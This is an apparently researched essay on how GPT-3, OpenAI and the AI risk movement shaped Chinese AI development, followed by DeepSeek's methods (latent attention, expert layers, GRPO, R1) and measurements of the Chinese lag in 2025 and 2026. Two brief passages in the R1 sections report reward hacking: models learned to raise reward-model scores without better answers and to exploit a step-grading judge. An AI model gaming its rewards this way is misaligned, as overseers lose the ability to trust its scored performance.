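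China took 17 months to match GPT-3 in training computation and may have taken longer to match its ability. The lag of 11 months before the first Chinese model with more parameters is therefore misleading. Most of the Chinese models worked mainly in Chinese, so direct comparisons with GPT-3 are difficult, but Cottier judged that GLM-130B, a bilingual model that Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu AI released in August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, was probably better than GPT-3.

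### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier studied how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3, and what slowed them down, through case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. The case studies draw on papers, cost estimates and conversations with researchers. Cottier counts a model as GPT-3-like if it is dense, predicts text one token at a time and took at least 10²³ operations to train. PanGu-α was trained with less compute than that. Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are on Cottier's wider list of GPT-3-like models, along with models from South Korea and Israel.

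DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, and published it a year later. That was about the lead experts had expected. Researchers from OpenAI and Stanford thought the leading developers would have a head start of six to nine months, according to ActuIA's *Focus on PanGu-Alpha, the language model built with 25 billion more parameters*. But it took 23 months for anyone who had set out to replicate GPT-3 to succeed and publish the result. Meta did this in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which researchers could download on request.

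Computing power was the biggest obstacle. Cottier estimates that in a typical project it cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. The data cost far less. Chinese teams faced the same obstacle. Alibaba planned to train PLUG, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 128 chips for 120 days, but cut the run to 35 days. State laboratories helped by providing computing power. Peng Cheng, for example, let Baidu use its Huawei chips for Titan.

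The next obstacle after computation was skill. Training runs on hundreds of chips fail in ways that few people had seen, and Cottier thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. About four such people would be enough for a team with $10 million to spend on computing. A team with only $2 million would have to make so few mistakes that just three to seven laboratories in the world had the people and equipment to succeed.

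Free software reduced the skill needed to train a large model. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large model across many chips. Meta used it for OPT-175B, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it for one of its own models. Huawei and Baidu had their own software, but Baidu's engineers cite Nvidia's method among those they built on. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had a commercial reason to give the program away. But its engineers used the program to build a model based heavily on GPT-2, so OpenAI's work influenced even this tool.

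Cottier ranks publicity above sponsored computing and free software as a cause of the spread. Most of the excitement came some weeks after the paper, when people with access to GPT-3 began posting its output on Twitter. The publicity had an additional effect in China because OpenAI did not offer its service there. Ding and Xiao found that this made people anxious about being shut out of a technological revolution. Chinese companies that had seen GPT-3 working but could not buy access to it also had a good reason to build their own models.

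The richest laboratories, such as Google and DeepMind, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that large language models were very useful and improved predictably with size. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that people at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation a push. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

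### Hao's argument about ideology

Hao draws a much stronger conclusion from the same period. In *Empire of AI* she reports the view of a Chinese researcher that no team in China could have raised so much money for a technology without a proven use. She concludes that OpenAI's ideology made the difference. Her argument has four steps:

1. Before GPT-3, nobody had shown that such an expensive model would be useful.
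2. Chinese backers would not have paid for it without that proof.
3. OpenAI paid because its leaders believed they were on the way to AGI.
4. Without a belief like theirs, nobody else would have paid either.

No one had proof that a larger model would be able to translate or answer questions. The scaling curves that Baidu published in 2017 and OpenAI published in 2020 predicted only how well a larger model would guess the next word. GPT-2 had given some hints of broader abilities, but its scores on most tasks were poor.

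The claim about Chinese backers is plausible but rests on one person's judgement. The big companies, at least, had enough money, since OpenAI's whole effort cost about as much as Baidu had offered for Hinton's group in 2012. China also had some people who wanted to build AGI. Ding and Xiao describe the Beijing academy as China's most ambitious attempt to do so, and it had state money 18 months before GPT-3. But it did not train a large language model until OpenAI had done so. Either its leaders did not yet believe that scaling would lead to AGI, or they believed it but could not spend heavily on scaling. Both possibilities fit the Chinese researcher's account.

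Hao's view of OpenAI's motives also has good support. In Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, she argues that profit does not fully explain the industry's behaviour, because the business case for ever-larger models is not entirely sound. She thinks a quasi-religious belief in AGI explains the rest.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had reached a similar diagnosis, though Gwern thought OpenAI's belief in scaling was correct. Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals could easily have afforded the same experiment but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In this account, Google's researchers were too practical to gamble on an expensive speculation, while DeepMind's leaders expected to build AGI piece by piece, imitating the parts of the brain. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it could not win with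 that approach and had more reason to bet on a simple idea that others dismissed.

Gwern and Hao disagree about whether the bet was wise, but both think that very few people would have made it. Hao concludes that nobody else would ever have made it, which neither position requires. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she argues that scaling was a choice, because companies could have looked for better algorithms that needed less data and computation. OpenAI rejected that path as too slow because it saw AGI as a race with one winner. But better algorithms also make large models cheaper to build, so a company that found them would have had less reason to avoid scaling.

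### Google and Meta as comparison cases

Google and Meta had far more money than OpenAI, but neither built GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B seven months after Yuan 1.0, and Google published PaLM, its first dense model larger than GPT-3, in April 2022, four months after Baidu announced Titan. Caution about financing an unproven technology was therefore not peculiar to China. The American companies' slowness supports Hao's argument by making OpenAI look more unusual, but it also means that the Chinese delay reveals little about China.

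Google's work is also the best evidence that scaling did not depend on OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer, and in October 2019 it published T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, it announced Meena, a chatbot that took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, a third of GPT-3's computation. It published its 600-billion-parameter sparse model in June 2020, too soon after GPT-3 to be a response. Google was already paying for experiments nearly as large as GPT-3, and better translation and chatbots were sufficient reasons to do so, whatever its managers thought about AGI.

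The most concrete form of the argument that scaling was inevitable is based on how quickly models grew before GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia then built a model with 8 billion, Google one with 11 billion, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. Other companies had increased the size of the largest model elevenfold in a year. Another year at that pace would have produced a model of GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3 itself.

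The calculation probably understates the delay. All three companies had seen GPT-2, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Costs also rise with each step, and managers who will approve a million-dollar experiment may refuse a ten-million-dollar one. Cottier combined three methods to estimate how early GPT-3 was. The average trend in training computation would have put a model like it in June 2022. Adjusting for record-breaking models, which are often ten times above the average, gave July 2020. One researcher's impression implied May 2021. Cottier's weighted average is that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early, with a range of 5 to 17. The three dates span nearly two years, so this average depends heavily on the weights, and Cottier gave half the weight to the July 2020 estimate, which implied that GPT-3 was only two months early.

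Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had kept its results to itself, another organisation would have discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws within about six months, though it could have taken as long as 18. The discovery would probably have taken longer if OpenAI had never existed, because there would have been no GPT-2 either.

Without OpenAI, Chinese companies could have followed Google, which they already had some practice doing. Baidu's first ERNIE models were about the size of Google's BERT, a 2018 language model with some 350 million parameters. Tsinghua and the Beijing academy took 17 months to release a model as large as Google's T5, and Inspur took just as long to match GPT-3. If Google had reached GPT-3's level a year later than OpenAI did, a similar lag would have put China there in late 2022. This is a rough guess, partly because excitement about GPT-3 may have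 helped Chinese developers catch up with T5. On this estimate, China without OpenAI would have been about a year behind its actual position.

### Cheaper chips and a later start

Hardware improvements strengthen the case for a short delay. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier. Most of the saving probably came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which is up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. The A100 came out in the same month as GPT-3, so Nvidia must have designed it without knowing how GPT-3 would turn out.

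If nobody had tried the experiment in 2020, a laboratory could have run it by 2022 for perhaps $2 million or $3 million, even without the software and know-how that others published in the meantime. A manager at Baidu or Google could have approved that spending without believing in AGI. The overhang argument also applies, since the late starter could have moved quickly to much larger models.

This argument works well for a delay of two years but less well for longer ones. A sevenfold saving in two years reflects one unusually good generation of chips and might not repeat on schedule. As Ngo points out, the AI boom paid for much of the later hardware. A late starter would also have had to learn what OpenAI and others learned between 2020 and 2022 about training, data and products, and some of that takes time however cheap the chips are.

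A speculative essay from 2025 presents the argument as a story about a world where Yudkowsky never influenced anyone important and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the AI research. Language models are a dull feature of cloud computing, about halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability, and companies use them to write emails and answer customers. Nobody talks about AGI, so there is no hurry to make the models bigger. Hobbyists eventually notice that larger models are much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. By 2027 the companies are spending billions of dollars on far better chips, and their models soon catch up with those in the real world, but with few safeguards and little public discussion of the risks.

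The essay acknowledges that this is a story and not evidence, but the story is useful for separating two claims that people often conflate. In it, the AI risk movement brought language models forward by several years but made little difference to when the most dangerous systems arrived. Somebody could therefore accept Hao's account of 2020 and still doubt that the movement shortened the time until very advanced AI.

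The weakest part of the story is its supply of chips. Without a boom to pay for new factories, the companies should run short of chips as soon as they start to scale up. The author avoids this by inventing a pandemic-era agreement in which the Dutch company ASML licenses its chip-making technology to several manufacturers, who then expand. Without that agreement, the late rise would be slower. The story also depends on all the big companies overlooking scaling for years, even though Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were competing to build larger models in 2019.

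### Belief in AGI and worry about risk

Even if Hao is right that ideology produced GPT-3, the AI risk movement may not have produced it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she describes two beliefs, that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems and that it could kill everyone. Someone can hold either without the other. Only the second is specific to the movement, and the first is the more obvious reason to build a very large model.

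The hope of reaching AGI through sheer computing power is older than the AI risk movement. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computation and predicted that computers good enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Sutskever, whom Brown and colleagues credit as an early advocate of scaling, belongs to this tradition. Radford, who first showed that a language model could learn from a few examples in its input, more or less belongs to it too.

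But the movement did contribute to GPT-3. Amodei designed and led the research, and he wanted stronger models partly for safety work. Brown and colleagues also thank Christiano and Irving, two safety researchers, for early discussions about scaling. OpenAI would probably not have existed in the same form without worry about AI risk. Hao told Analyse Asia that OpenAI could not match Google's salaries, so it used its nonprofit mission to recruit Sutskever. That mission combined hopes for AGI with distrust of Google's control over it.

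Without the worry about AI risk, most of the believers in scaling would still have been working in AI, several of them probably at Google. They would have had more chips there than at OpenAI in its early years, but also managers who wanted a product. Google's spending on Meena suggests they could have got a good deal of money, though Gwern's description of the company suggests they would have had to wait for it. A delay of six months to two years seems most likely, with a similar delay for the Chinese companies that followed. Not all of that delay is due to the movement, because Musk and Altman might have founded a rival to Google anyway, for ambition or profit.

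## DeepSeek and Qwen after ChatGPT, 2022 to January 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, several Chinese companies already had language models larger than GPT-3, but none had turned one into a popular product. Over the next two years, Chinese companies and investors spent heavily to catch up. DeepSeek, the developer that got closest, came out of a hedge fund that had bought its first 10,000 advanced chips before ChatGPT came out. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown a model of that kind four months earlier.

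### The rush to build chatbots

Robin Li demonstrated Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT came out. He showed recorded examples instead of a live conversation, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. The general public got access on 31 August, about two weeks after China's new rules on generative AI took effect.

Baidu announced its Titan model in December 2021 but didn't show the public a chatbot of this kind for another 15 months. The delay was probably partly technical, since Baidu listed learning from human feedback among the techniques behind Ernie Bot, and OpenAI had added that step between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But Google also held back a capable chatbot. Managers at both companies seem to have doubted that releasing a program prone to making things up was worth the embarrassment, until ChatGPT showed how many people would use one anyway.

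Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen, usually shortened to Qwen, on 11 April 2023. Junyang Lin, the first author of the M6-10T paper, became the team's technical lead, so Qwen partly continued work that Alibaba had begun before ChatGPT. In August the company released a small version as an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters for others to run, study and modify. Alibaba had an ordinary commercial reason to do this, because it rents out computing power and any firm that builds on Qwen is a possible customer.

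Investors put most of their money into a handful of start-ups:

| Start-up | Founded | Money raised | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | April 2023 | $350 million | April and October 2023 |
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | 2.5 billion yuan (about $340 million) | during 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | over $1 billion | February 2024 |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | about $600 million | March 2024 |

That is about $2.3 billion in just over a year, compared with the $10 billion of extra investment worldwide that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. Alibaba had a share in all four companies. Zhipu and MiniMax predate ChatGPT, and MiniMax's founder came from SenseTime, but investors had not offered language-model companies anything like these sums before.

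Some of the money was lost quickly. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, came out of retirement after ChatGPT and started a company with $50 million. He soon handed it over to Meituan and lost his stake, according to a translator's note in Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*. *The Madness of High-Flyer* contains two long interviews with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

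ChatGPT also discouraged some Chinese investors and large companies. In the second interview, from July 2024 (available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*), Liang recalls that they thought the gap was too big and chose to work on applications. OpenAI's success brought a lot of money into Chinese AI, but much of it therefore went to products that used existing methods.

### Llama as a shortcut

A company that wanted a chatbot quickly could copy Llama, the language model Meta published in February 2023. Meta described the network in detail and gave researchers the weights, which soon leaked to the public. Llama 2, released that July, was free for most commercial uses. The first Qwen models and DeepSeek's first general language model, released in November 2023, largely followed Llama's design.

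In the 2024 interview, as ChinaTalk translates it, Liang said that copying Llama made sense for companies that only wanted applications, but he thought its design was two generations behind the best foreign work in efficiency. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computation of the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two from weaker designs and training methods and another factor of two from getting less out of their data. These were guesses about competitors who kept their methods secret, but they explain why DeepSeek started by redesigning the network.

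Meta is not linked to the AI risk movement, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. But Meta's first very large language model was a replication of GPT-3, and its engineers used DeepMind's research on scaling to help choose Llama's size and amount of training data. Llama also used a method of encoding each word's position that Jianlin Su and colleagues in Shenzhen had published in 2021. By 2023 it was already hard to find a large language model based only on American or only on Chinese research.

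### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and was convinced by 2008 that it would change the world. He tried several uses for it before settling on finance, and in 2015 he and some university friends founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to choose trades. Most accounts give that year, but Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, gives 2016. By the end of 2021 High-Flyer managed nearly $14 billion, according to Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*. Part of its success came from exploiting the impulsive trading of small investors, who dominate China's stock market. This is a clear example of an independent driver, since views on AGI did not affect how those investors traded.

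The fund had about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019, when it built its first supercomputer for around 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan on a second one with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The timing was lucky, because the US government banned sales of the A100 to China in October 2022. Yu Lili reports that by 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips.

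High-Flyer's engineers saved money by fitting the chips into ordinary server slots instead of buying Nvidia's complete machines. This slowed communication between the chips, so the engineers wrote their own software to manage it. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the cluster cost about half as much to build as Nvidia's version, delivered 80% of its performance and used less than 60% of the power. DeepSeek later needed the same skill at managing communication between chips to train large models on restricted chips.

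A billion yuan was about $155 million, three times Cottier's estimate for OpenAI's whole GPT-3 effort, although that estimate covers using chips, not buying them. So at least one private Chinese firm was willing to spend so much on AI hardware without a product in mind. That counts against the view of Hao's Chinese source that no team in the country could have raised such a sum for an unproven technology. Liang controlled a profitable company, so High-Flyer didn't have to raise the money.

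But OpenAI had some influence on the 2021 purchase. Liang told Yu Lili that for specialists the new era began with AlexNet in 2012, and that GPT-3 later made it clear that AI would need a great deal of computing power. The fund's stock of chips grew from a thousand in 2019, before GPT-3, to ten thousand in 2021. It had already grown tenfold in the four years to 2019, so the fund might have made another large purchase without GPT-3, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

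High-Flyer also owned the cluster for more than a year without announcing a large language model. At the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, it started hiring people to build one. In April 2023 it announced that it would work on AGI, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Lazarus adds that the fund was under pressure from financial regulators and that the move suited the government's interest in advanced AI. That may have affected the timing, but Liang himself mentions ChatGPT as the trigger.

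### Where Liang's interest in AGI came from

Liang told Yu Lili in 2023 that he could probably find no commercial justification for DeepSeek, because basic research has such a low return. He compared buying chips to buying a piano, which makes sense for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it. He said AGI was probably one of the hardest problems to take on after finance. He also conjectured that human thought may essentially be a process of weaving language, in which case a language model could become a humanlike intelligence.

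By July 2024 Liang was talking more about China. He thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years by which people often said Chinese AI was behind. In his view Chinese companies had treated improvements in computing as something that fell from the sky every 18 months, and were now treating the scaling laws the same way. He wanted China to contribute instead of always following. He told Yu Lili that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

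DeepSeek's hiring fits this ambition. Liang said that the team behind its second model, V2, included nobody who had returned from abroad and was mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. Ten years earlier, Baidu had needed a laboratory in California. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from published papers and code, and foreign influence of that kind is much harder to exclude from a comparison than influence through people.

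The AI risk movement contributed something to the goal of building AGI. DeepMind's Shane Legg helped popularise the term in the 2000s, and DeepMind and OpenAI made AGI a respectable goal for a company. Liang cited OpenAI's early investors, who had not been thinking about returns, as a precedent for funding such research. But he had already believed in AI's importance for two years when DeepMind was founded, and AI researchers have wanted to build a machine as intelligent as a person since the field began.

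He probably took from OpenAI the more specific belief that large language models were the way to reach AGI, but he does not seem to have adopted its worry about catastrophe. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". The GPT-3 story left it unclear whether people would fund large experiments out of hope for AGI without also fearing it. DeepSeek is a case where this happened, though only after OpenAI had shown that the experiments worked.

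### What DeepSeek took and what it added

The table lists the main methods behind R1. Each addition stands next to the work it built on, and bold type marks risk-linked sources.

| What DeepSeek took | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|
| The transformer (Google, 2017) | Multi-head latent attention, which needs much less memory (May 2024) |
| Sparse models made of experts (Google, 2017 and 2020) | Smaller and more numerous experts, plus shared ones (January 2024) |
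| Llama's published design (Meta, 2023) | Replaced in May 2024 with the two designs above |
| Scaling laws (**OpenAI**, 2020; **DeepMind**, 2022) | New measurements on its own data (January 2024) |
| Learning from human feedback (**OpenAI** and **DeepMind**, 2017) and the algorithm usually used for it (**OpenAI**, 2017) | Group relative policy optimisation, a cheaper algorithm (February 2024) |
| Proof that long reasoning could be trained (**OpenAI's o1**, September 2024) | R1-Zero, which learned to reason without human examples (January 2025) |

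The ideas DeepSeek borrowed from Google and Meta are mostly about how to build the network. OpenAI and DeepMind, the sources linked to the AI risk movement, contributed work on how large to make it and how to train it once it can predict text. Without that work, DeepSeek would still have had the parts for an efficient language model, but much less guidance on its size and later training.

### Less memory and more experts

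A transformer uses attention to relate each token (a word or part of a word) to the tokens before it. For every token it has read, it stores two sets of numbers called keys and values. Keys help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values hold the information that later tokens take from it. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The amount of stored data grows with the length of a conversation and can fill a chip's memory before computation becomes the limit.

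DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 128 attention heads, and each uses 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value. A standard transformer of this size would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list and uses learned weights to recover what each head needs from it. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the list's length as 512, plus 64 numbers for the token's position, so V3 stores 576 numbers instead of 32,768.

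A text of 10,000 tokens takes up about 0.7 gigabytes across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number. It would otherwise take up 40 gigabytes, half the memory of a large A100. This comparison overstates the practical advantage, because many rival models already saved memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Yu Lili reports that V2 cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The idea came from a young researcher who had been reviewing how attention had developed, and a team then spent months making it work.

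The other main saving came from sending each token through only a few of the network's many subnetworks, called experts, as Alibaba's M6 did. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek made its experts smaller than those in Google's earlier sparse models and used more of them for each token. This takes about the same amount of computation but allows many more combinations, so each expert can specialise much more narrowly. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of 64 raises the number of combinations to 4.4 billion.

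V3 also has one shared expert in each of these layers, which processes every token. It can learn things that are always useful, such as basic grammar, so the other 256 don't each have to. The model also tends to choose a few experts too often, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty interferes with learning. V3's engineers instead gave each expert a number that they adjusted after every training step, making overused experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely.

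According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million. By the formula from the GPT-3 period, V3's main training run used about ten times as much computation as GPT-3's, but it cost less than half of what Cottier thinks GPT-3's final run cost. Part of the saving came from better chips and from V3's use of less precise numbers for many calculations.

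The $5.6 million leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. ChinaTalk cites an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, compared with the 10,000 A100s it acknowledged. But V2 was cheap enough to run that DeepSeek priced it in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said DeepSeek was still making a small profit at 1 yuan.

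### Group relative policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward means little by itself, because 1 point may be excellent for a hard question and unremarkable for an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI published in 2017, therefore trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. This network is usually about as large as the model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

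DeepSeek's researchers got rid of the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from February of that year. Their method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others. If answer *i* earns a reward of *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The questions therefore have to be ones the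 model gets right only some of the time.

In the first tests, a model with 7 billion parameters made moderate gains, rising from 82.9% to 88.2% on school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found in *DeepSeek-R1* that OpenAI's algorithm did much worse than DeepSeek's with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. The main advantage of DeepSeek's version is that it needs less computing power and less tuning, which matters a great deal to a company short of chips.

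### R1-Zero and R1

Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Developers then usually taught models to do this by training them on solutions that people had written. Guo and colleagues suspected that such examples limited models, because people leave out much of their checking and backtracking. To make R1-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text.

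A program rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its code passed the tests. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model more often went back over its own reasoning. Part of the improvement reflects the training set-up, since performance jumped when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 training steps.

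R1-Zero was built on V3, whose training data contained many worked solutions, including some that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted online. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model much more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. The team's early attempts with models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because those models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

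R1-Zero's solutions were also unpleasant to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For R1, the engineers started with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning. To make R1 helpful and safe in general conversation, they used reward models, which are trained to score answers, in the style of OpenAI's work on human feedback. But the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model came from another DeepSeek model, not from people. The team used these scores for only the last 400 training steps, because R1 learned to get higher scores without giving better answers.

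| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025, held after R1's release | 80% | 75% |
| Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 roughly matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, but was well behind it in factual knowledge. The additional training for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. DeepSeek published the weights of both models. It also used 800,000 of the training examples it had produced for R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, a technique called distillation. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a similar Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone.

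### Discovery or imitation

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not explain the method, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, whereas Chinese developers had taken 17 months to match GPT-3's training computation. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025.

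DeepSeek was clearly working in this direction before o1. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm seven months earlier and had already used it on mathematics. In July 2024, two months before o1, Liang told Yu Lili that mathematics and code were natural testing grounds for AGI. He reasoned that they are, somewhat like Go, closed systems where a model can check its answers and might teach itself to a high level, which is close to a description of R1-Zero.

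An expanded version of the R1 paper may contain even stronger evidence. In it, Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. The phrase "prior to the launch" of o1 in their account could mean that they ran the experiment before o1 launched, or only that they chose a base model released before o1 so that it could not have learned from o1's answers.

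The run could have taken place before o1's release. Alibaba had released the base model about five weeks earlier, and training the much larger R1-Zero for a similar number of steps took only 198 hours on 512 chips. But DeepSeek described the experiment only after OpenAI had begun investigating whether DeepSeek had copied its models, so DeepSeek had a motive to stress its independence. Dated records would show when the run took place. Even if it came after o1, the result shows that a model could learn to reason this way without having seen o1's output.

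DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that o1 gave the team confidence more than instructions. The team tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, which both OpenAI and DeepMind had explored, but found that steps were hard to define and that the model learned to exploit the judge scoring them. It also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, but a text has far more possible continuations than a board game. A team that knew OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to spend time on these methods. Both came from risk-linked sources, so such sources can evidently delay a follower as well as help it.

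Still, knowing that a method works is valuable to a team whose first experiments have failed. DeepSeek's small models had not improved, and without o1 its managers might have concluded that the method did not work. OpenAI's influence also began before o1, since the press had reported in November 2023 and July 2024 that OpenAI was working on better reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen team released a reasoning model, QwQ, eight days after DeepSeek's preview, and Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot's engineers had also found that simple rewards for correct answers worked without tree search or step-by-step grading. The close timing looks like a response to o1, but base models may also have recently become good enough for the method to work, as DeepSeek's trouble with small models suggests. Both explanations are probably true, so R1 was probably an informed imitation of o1 by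 a team already partway to discovering the method independently.

If OpenAI had never released o1, DeepSeek's R1 would probably have come several months to a year later. The experiment behind R1 was cheap for anyone who already had a model like V3, so nobody needed a special belief in AGI to approve it. GPT-3 was very different because its expensive part was also the unproven part. OpenAI still influenced DeepSeek more broadly, since Liang had bought his 10,000 chips after seeing GPT-3 and hired his team after seeing ChatGPT.

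## The Chinese lag in 2025 and 2026 and what it can show

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI did, but Chinese companies have usually taken longer to catch up. By most measurements from 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones. Such a short lag is only weak evidence that China would have built these systems anyway, because a company that copies quickly also has a short lag. In 2026 the US government accused six Chinese developers of copying on a very large scale.

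### Measurements in months

The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It took 14 months, until May 2024, for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

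For each day, Epoch measured the lag as the time since the best American score was last no more than one point above the best Chinese score to date. This rule favors the country that is behind. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and came out on 7 April 2026, exactly eight months after GPT-5. But no American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the lag under Epoch's rule was less than five months.

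A newer comparison by Epoch AI covers open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore equal four months or more than eight, depending on how it is converted into time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also gives four months, citing a Mozilla report.

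The US standards institute got a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It treated AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields tested. It set the scale so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

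DeepSeek was more optimistic about V4, which it estimated to be three to six months behind. Its own test results were more flattering still. According to CAISI, they put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
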